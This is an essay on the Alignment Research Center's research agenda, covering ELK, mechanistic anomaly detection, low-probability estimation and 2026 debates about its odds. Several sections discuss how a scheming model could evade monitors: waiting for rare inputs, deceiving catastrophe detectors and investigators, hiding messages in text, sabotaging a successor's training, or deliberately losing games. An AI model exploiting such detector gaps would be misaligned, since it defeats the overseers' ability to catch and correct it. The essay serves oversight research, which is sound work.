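The smallest network has to choose the smaller of two numbers. It gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores follows one of six simple formulas, depending on the two numbers. Four of the formulas always give the right answer. The other two multiply the numbers by coefficients that should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048. As a result, the network is wrong in about one in 13,000 cases. Calculating this error rate takes a handful of operations, whereas estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. Under surprise accounting, the explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, which plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that produced the network.

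Checking every formula doesn't scale, because the number of formulas grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For the network with 432, it looked for neurons with recognisable roles and found 5 among the 16. For example, one neuron tracks the largest number before the most recent number, and others do the same but leave out a particular position.

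ARC used this idea to build its own network by hand, with 22 neurons and an accuracy of 99 per cent. But it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design. Most of the 11 remaining neurons have dense connections, and ARC had no way to deal with the errors from its approximations. As a result, it couldn't adequately estimate the network's accuracy from what it had learned. By contrast, sampling 10,000 random lists typically gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

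ARC has made this an open challenge. The method must estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network mechanistically and do as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so that one lucky guess doesn't count. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough.

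## How much safety a solution to each narrower problem would give

A method that explained ARC's network with 432 parameters would be a research breakthrough, but it wouldn't make any AI system safer by itself. What it would be worth depends on the larger problem it helps to solve. Suppose researchers had completely solved ELK, MAD, LPE or the problem of matching sampling. Against the four benefits that ARC hoped for in 2021, the solutions compare as follows:

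| Solved problem | Truthful answers | Many kinds of question | Unfamiliar situations | Modest extra cost | What else people would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | Yes, except where the predictor itself is mistaken | Yes, if people already understand the question | Yes | Yes | The right questions, and the will to act on the answers |
| MAD | No, only a warning | No, one behaviour at a time | Partly, since it may also flag harmless surprises | Yes, if false alarms are rare | Trusted data, and someone who can act on a flag in time |
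| LPE | No, only a probability | No, only how often a defined failure happens | Only if the assumed inputs cover them | Yes | A catastrophe detector that the model can't fool, and a description of the inputs |
| Matching sampling | No, only an estimate | Yes, if someone can write the question as a calculation | Only on average | Perhaps not, since finding the explanation could double the cost of training | A way to find explanations, a way to handle real data, and a definition of good behaviour |

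Only ELK gives answers in words. A reply from ARC in the comments on *Returning to ARC* illustrates this with a chess program that sometimes decides to play badly. An honest reporter could tell us that the program isn't trying. ARC's estimator would never output the word "trying", but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would be lower in games the program has decided to lose, because the explanation behind the estimate has to include whatever makes it lose. The operator can learn from this that something is wrong, but only if they ask for an estimate of a quantity that the problem affects.

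The narrower problems also require someone to define a bad outcome in advance, because nobody can calculate a failure rate without deciding what counts as failure. Another commenter on the same post doubted that any analysis of a model could supply that definition. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful or negligent, depending on what the person wanted and on facts that are neither in the instruction nor in the model. ELK partly avoids this problem, because an honest reporter would only have to supply plain facts, which people could then judge.

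### Acting on a flag

Johnston and colleagues suggest using a flag to filter out the anomalous episode or to start a deeper investigation. During training, a developer can do either before the model learns from the episode, but this is harder once the model is acting in the world. Matolcsi points out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, his second post on ARC's agenda, that an AI planning one catastrophic theft may not bother to fake the cameras if it knows that people aren't constantly watching. A flag raised after the theft wouldn't recover the diamond, so the operator would have to hold back each risky action until the detector had checked it.

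People also have to check the flags. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand. Reviewers then have about 1,000 false alarms a day, which take 83 hours to check at five minutes each. A reviewer who has just approved hundreds of harmless actions might also approve a real betrayal.

A detector would help most where people would recognise the problem as soon as they looked. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* complained that developers had supervised their best models so poorly that for weeks nobody noticed the models hacking outside companies. A flag could have alerted the developers weeks earlier. It would help much less if reviewers looked at the flagged action and couldn't tell what it was for.

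This is why a detector that flags everything unfamiliar may be enough against betrayal but not for ELK, which is meant for plans that people can't judge by looking. If the detector flags such a plan, the owner learns that it is unusual but still doesn't know whether the diamond will be there.

Such a detector could also make an AI system less useful. People want powerful AI systems partly because they can do things nobody has done before, and the detector would stop those actions most often. A developer who switched it off would get more work out of the same model. In 2021, ARC limited how much a solution could disadvantage the developers who used it, to avoid giving them this incentive.

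### What a low failure rate leaves out

LPE estimates how often a catastrophe detector will report a catastrophe. The real risk has two parts:

Pr(catastrophe) = Pr(catastrophe that the detector reports) + Pr(catastrophe that it misses).

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each input, and the detector misses 1 per cent of catastrophes. Developers train the model until the estimated risk falls to one in a trillion. If training doesn't reduce the catastrophes the detector misses, the real risk is still about one in 100 million, or 10,000 times the estimate. Training could also make missed catastrophes more likely, if the model learns to cause harm in ways the detector can't detect.

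In a reply in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC accepts a version of this problem. It suggests using the estimator to estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover is so well hidden that the investigation would find nothing. The next step would be to estimate what a large investigation would find if people first shut down all AI systems, at the moment when the evidence would be most damning. ARC says such estimates would give it "most of what we want" but would still be "far from bulletproof".

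This would be a considerable gain over an ordinary test, because developers can't answer the question by sampling. Nobody will shut down every AI system just to see what an investigation finds. But the estimator would need a description of the shutdown and the investigation, including how people would interpret the evidence. If the AI could deceive even those investigators, the estimate would remain low.

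Some catastrophes also begin with a step that looks harmless. Winer, writing for ARC in 2026, counts it as a catastrophic failure if a model sabotages the training of a newer model that later carries out a coup. A detector would have to recognise the sabotage long before the coup. Another commenter on Christiano's post asked whether the agenda assumes that someone can already tell which short-term behaviour leads to long-term catastrophe. The agenda does assume this, at least for LPE, because the catastrophe detector has to make that distinction.

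The assumed input distribution can make the estimate too low in a similar way. If a dangerous input is a million times more common in use than in the developers' distribution, the estimate understates its contribution to the real failure rate by a factor of a million. A scheming model has a reason to wait for inputs of this kind, like the factors of RSA-2048 in Christiano's example. A perfect solution to LPE would calculate the failure rate correctly for the distribution it was given, but wouldn't reveal that the distribution was wrong.

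### Average and worst cases

To match sampling, an estimator only needs to be accurate on average over random contexts, the strings that specify each question. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, with equal probability in most contexts. With 10,000 runs, sampling has an average squared error of 0.25/10,000, or 0.000025. An estimator could do as well even if it gave 0.5 when the true average was 1 in about one context in 10,000, as long as it was exactly right in all the others.

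Under the worst-case standard of 2021, the breaker could win by describing one of those contexts. The context that matters for safety may be an unusual one. A model that looks for a good moment to betray its operators is in effect searching for unusual contexts, and the estimator could be badly wrong in some of them.

ARC might recover some of the lost strength by giving the estimator a more structured distribution, from which the network looks like a typical draw. A guarantee about typical draws would then be relevant to that network, but Winer admits that ARC's ideas on this are half-baked.

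ARC also still considers the worst case. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, it replied to a question about models that game their training by saying that it would still test any algorithm against imagined adversaries, including a schemer that wants a low loss only because this helps it take over later. The conjecture on which ARC's plan depends allows some failures, so to pass this test the plan would also need an argument that a schemer couldn't exploit them.

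### Mechanistic anomaly detection in 2026

Winer lists five ingredients for aligning a powerful AI and marks only MAD as optional. He still thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking. But MAD is not yet a well-defined conjecture, and there is no serious evidence for it. He writes, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

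This is a large change from November 2022, when the Alignment Research Center divided its research about equally between formalising explanations, finding them, and using them for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). MAD was its original reason for wanting explanations.

The word "optional" makes sense for failures that people would recognise if they saw them. An estimator could predict such a failure, and developers could train against the estimate without checking whether a good result had an unusual cause. But the word doesn't fit sensor tampering, where the result looks good to everyone. In Winer's pipeline, a separate ingredient, the function that scores outcomes, has to handle this problem. Winer notes that MAD could help such a function distinguish a good world from hacked cameras. He expects it to be years before ARC can test its ideas for the function.

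ARC's replies on *Returning to ARC* suggest a similar order of work. ARC is currently trying to explain purely computational behaviour, and a second phase would extend this to things people can observe and easily define. The diamond is harder because nobody has a good definition of "the diamond is there" in terms of what the cameras show. ARC would like to define the diamond's presence as the property that causes certain regularities in the observations. It offers some thoughts about why this should work but calls them "far from a complete story". The original diamond example from 2021 is therefore still unsolved, and ARC plans to return to it only after solving several other problems.

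### The odds of success

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano now gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He considers ARC's approach "the most promising single backup plan" for that case.

Most current methods try to influence how a model generalises, to prevent malicious behaviour, or to detect misalignment. Christiano worries they could all fail together. Capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, no matter how developers adjust the details, and people might no longer recognise a harmful plan even if someone pointed it out. A training objective based on behaviour can't distinguish a good model from one that only acts well during training. ARC hopes an objective based on explanations could do so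 by penalising a model for what it would do in situations that developers can't reproduce.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. There are three goals:

1. Find explanations for the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently.

2. Do the same for models trained on real-world data, while separating facts about the environment from the workings of the model.

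3. Use the explanations to make estimates of the quality ARC wants, including answers that sampling can't provide but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If success removed the whole risk and depended entirely on ARC, a 10 per cent chance of success would lower the risk from 20 to 18 per cent. Christiano's reduction is a fifth of that, even though it includes some smaller ways ARC could help. His lower estimate seems reasonable, since success might not remove all the risk and somebody else might achieve it without ARC.

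He also gives an argument against working on a project like ARC. He thinks it is fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers will apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. In that case, improving how developers use those methods might reduce the risk more than inventing a backup. He answers that only a few people work on ambitious alternatives, and that a crisis would leave little time to start. He thinks evidence of danger might lead to months or years of delay, but probably not decades, and that more immediate threats would take up much of people's attention.

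Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because the technical bet is now specific enough to be proved wrong. The same post says that ARC would give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as training does. This is an important change from 2025, when Matolcsi complained that ARC kept postponing its hardest questions. But a failure within a year would be evidence mainly against ARC's methods for finding explanations. We would learn little from it about whether explanations could solve ELK, because ARC isn't currently working on that question.

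Matolcsi was far more pessimistic when he published his posts in 2025. He put the ambitious agenda's chance of success at about zero, while his former colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent. He was nervous about sounding overconfident, but said that if he thought the chance was any higher, he would feel obliged to work at ARC, given the stakes. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another building the road in New York. The first team stood for the researchers studying tiny networks, and the second for those discussing how to use explanations that nobody had yet found.

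These figures estimate different things, so they don't show a trend in ARC's confidence. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case at about 50 per cent, and in 2022 he put the chance that a formal claim about telling mechanisms apart was true at about 20 per cent. The 10 per cent in 2026 is the chance that ARC will achieve a different goal before a deadline, since none of the three ambitions requires a model to answer questions honestly.

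### What partial success would be worth

In a comment on Matolcsi's posts, Hilton wrote that the best case for ARC's research was an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He thought such a framework would quite likely be useful for something, for much the same reason that a complete understanding of a network would be. He considered MAD and LPE important as proofs of concept, which ARC could revise.

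Matolcsi agreed that the framework would be exciting but asked what it could do without a way to handle facts learned from data. After discussing this with others, Hilton could name only low probability estimation with a formally defined distribution and catastrophe as a possible use. He didn't find it especially compelling. This weakens the case for stopping at the framework, though the framework might still have uses that nobody has thought of.

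Matolcsi expected something smaller, though he thought there was a decent chance that ARC would stumble on a neat practical technique, as interpretability researchers did with sparse autoencoders. He didn't think hoping for such a find was the best way to choose research, and believed that ARC's staff would leave for other work if they shared his view of the main plan. But if the plan failed, he wanted people to judge ARC's results by the same standards as other interpretability research, and not to think less of ARC for having had a plan.

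A commenter on ARC's 2024 overview of its research questioned whether so many goals should depend on one idea. In the overview's diagram, heuristic explanations support LPE and ways of distinguishing mechanisms, which in turn support ELK and protection against deceptive alignment. The commenter liked the individual ideas but saw no strong evidence that all the others should rest on heuristic explanations. Stephen Wolfram could draw a similar diagram with cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules, at the base of all physics. Cellular automata might well be interesting, but the diagram wouldn't show that physics rests on them.

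The commenter objected more specifically that ARC had combined several separate projects. Studying when parts of a system are independent doesn't automatically show which interpretation of a network is right, and researchers can flag unusual behaviour without fully explaining it. The commenter wanted ARC to work more closely with other interpretability researchers and to try its ideas on real examples, such as asking which independence assumption describes the random texture of a cat's fur in an image model.

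Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said his reply didn't fully rebut it. He separated four claims about what an explanation should be, starting with the least specific:

1. It is mainly mathematical, and doesn't depend on a story that people can follow.

2. It also fits ARC's ideas about information, such as surprise accounting.

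3. It also relies, loosely, on assumptions of independence.

4. It also satisfies particular formal rules for estimators.

Hilton was comfortable defending the first claim and thought the second promising. He considered the third a reasonable guess that ARC shouldn't be too attached to, and said that ARC had spent too much effort on the fourth. His main argument for mathematics was that a powerful AI will have concepts that people have no words for, so explanations in the form of stories will eventually fail. He also said that interpretability had so far done little better than simple baselines on practical tasks. He thought empirical work more promising overall, but also wanted some theoretical work because empirical methods might all fail for the same reason.

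The commenter replied that practical gains were the wrong test for a young science, since nobody would have judged Darwin by whether he improved crop breeding. They also warned that "math isn't magic" and helps only once researchers have found the right setting for it. Hilton's concession means that ARC could drop a particular formal system and keep looking for mathematical explanations. This makes the agenda less fragile, but it also makes the failure of any one system weaker evidence against the whole approach. The concrete tests that ARC has since set itself, such as beating sampling on a given network, are therefore more useful than further argument about the diagram.

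*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* comes from a former critic who spent about three months on a work trial at ARC. The writer had thought it hopeless to combine logic and statistics in one kind of argument, but later admitted that this was wrong. The writer is now more optimistic about ARC's ideas but doesn't think the results so far are exciting enough to prove their value. The writer expects the ideas to be of little use against deception that relies on cryptography, such as messages hidden in ordinary text, though they might reveal early forms of it during training or in weaker models. On this view, ARC could make AI safer without coming close to its worst-case standard.

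Partial success might speed up AI development as well as make it safer. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* pointed out that someone with a very compact explanation of how an AI does something could probably build a more efficient AI to do it. This is less of a concern for ARC's explanations, which would be about as large as the models themselves, but it would still apply to a more compact by-product.

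### Whether this is a retreat

The strongest reason to call ARC's change of direction a retreat is that little of its 2021 work remains in its current research. ARC said in 2024 that it no longer pursued most of the approaches in its original report. MAD replaced them as the main route to ELK, and then became optional too. ARC would now have to explain simple networks, then large ones, and then models trained on real data before it could give the vault owner in its 2021 example an honest answer about the diamond.

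However, ARC never presented the narrower problems as a substitute for ELK. Its 2022 post describes the search for a normal reason as "a strategy for ELK" and suggests making it work for ELK before seeing how broadly it applies. *Returning to ARC* (2026) still says that ARC wants explanations in order to "detect and address misalignment". It also keeps the idea of training a model on the causes of what people observe, which the diamond example requires, though ARC has spent little time on this recently.

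ARC also wants more from an explanation than it did in 2022, when it sought the normal reason for one behaviour, such as a diamond appearing on camera. It now wants a single explanation that covers everything a model has learned. That is a harder problem than the one it set aside, so the change is better described as a postponement than a retreat. The delay matters because Christiano's 10 per cent estimate is for success by a deadline. ARC could achieve all three of its goals just before AI becomes broadly superhuman and still have no way to tell a real diamond from a perfect fake.
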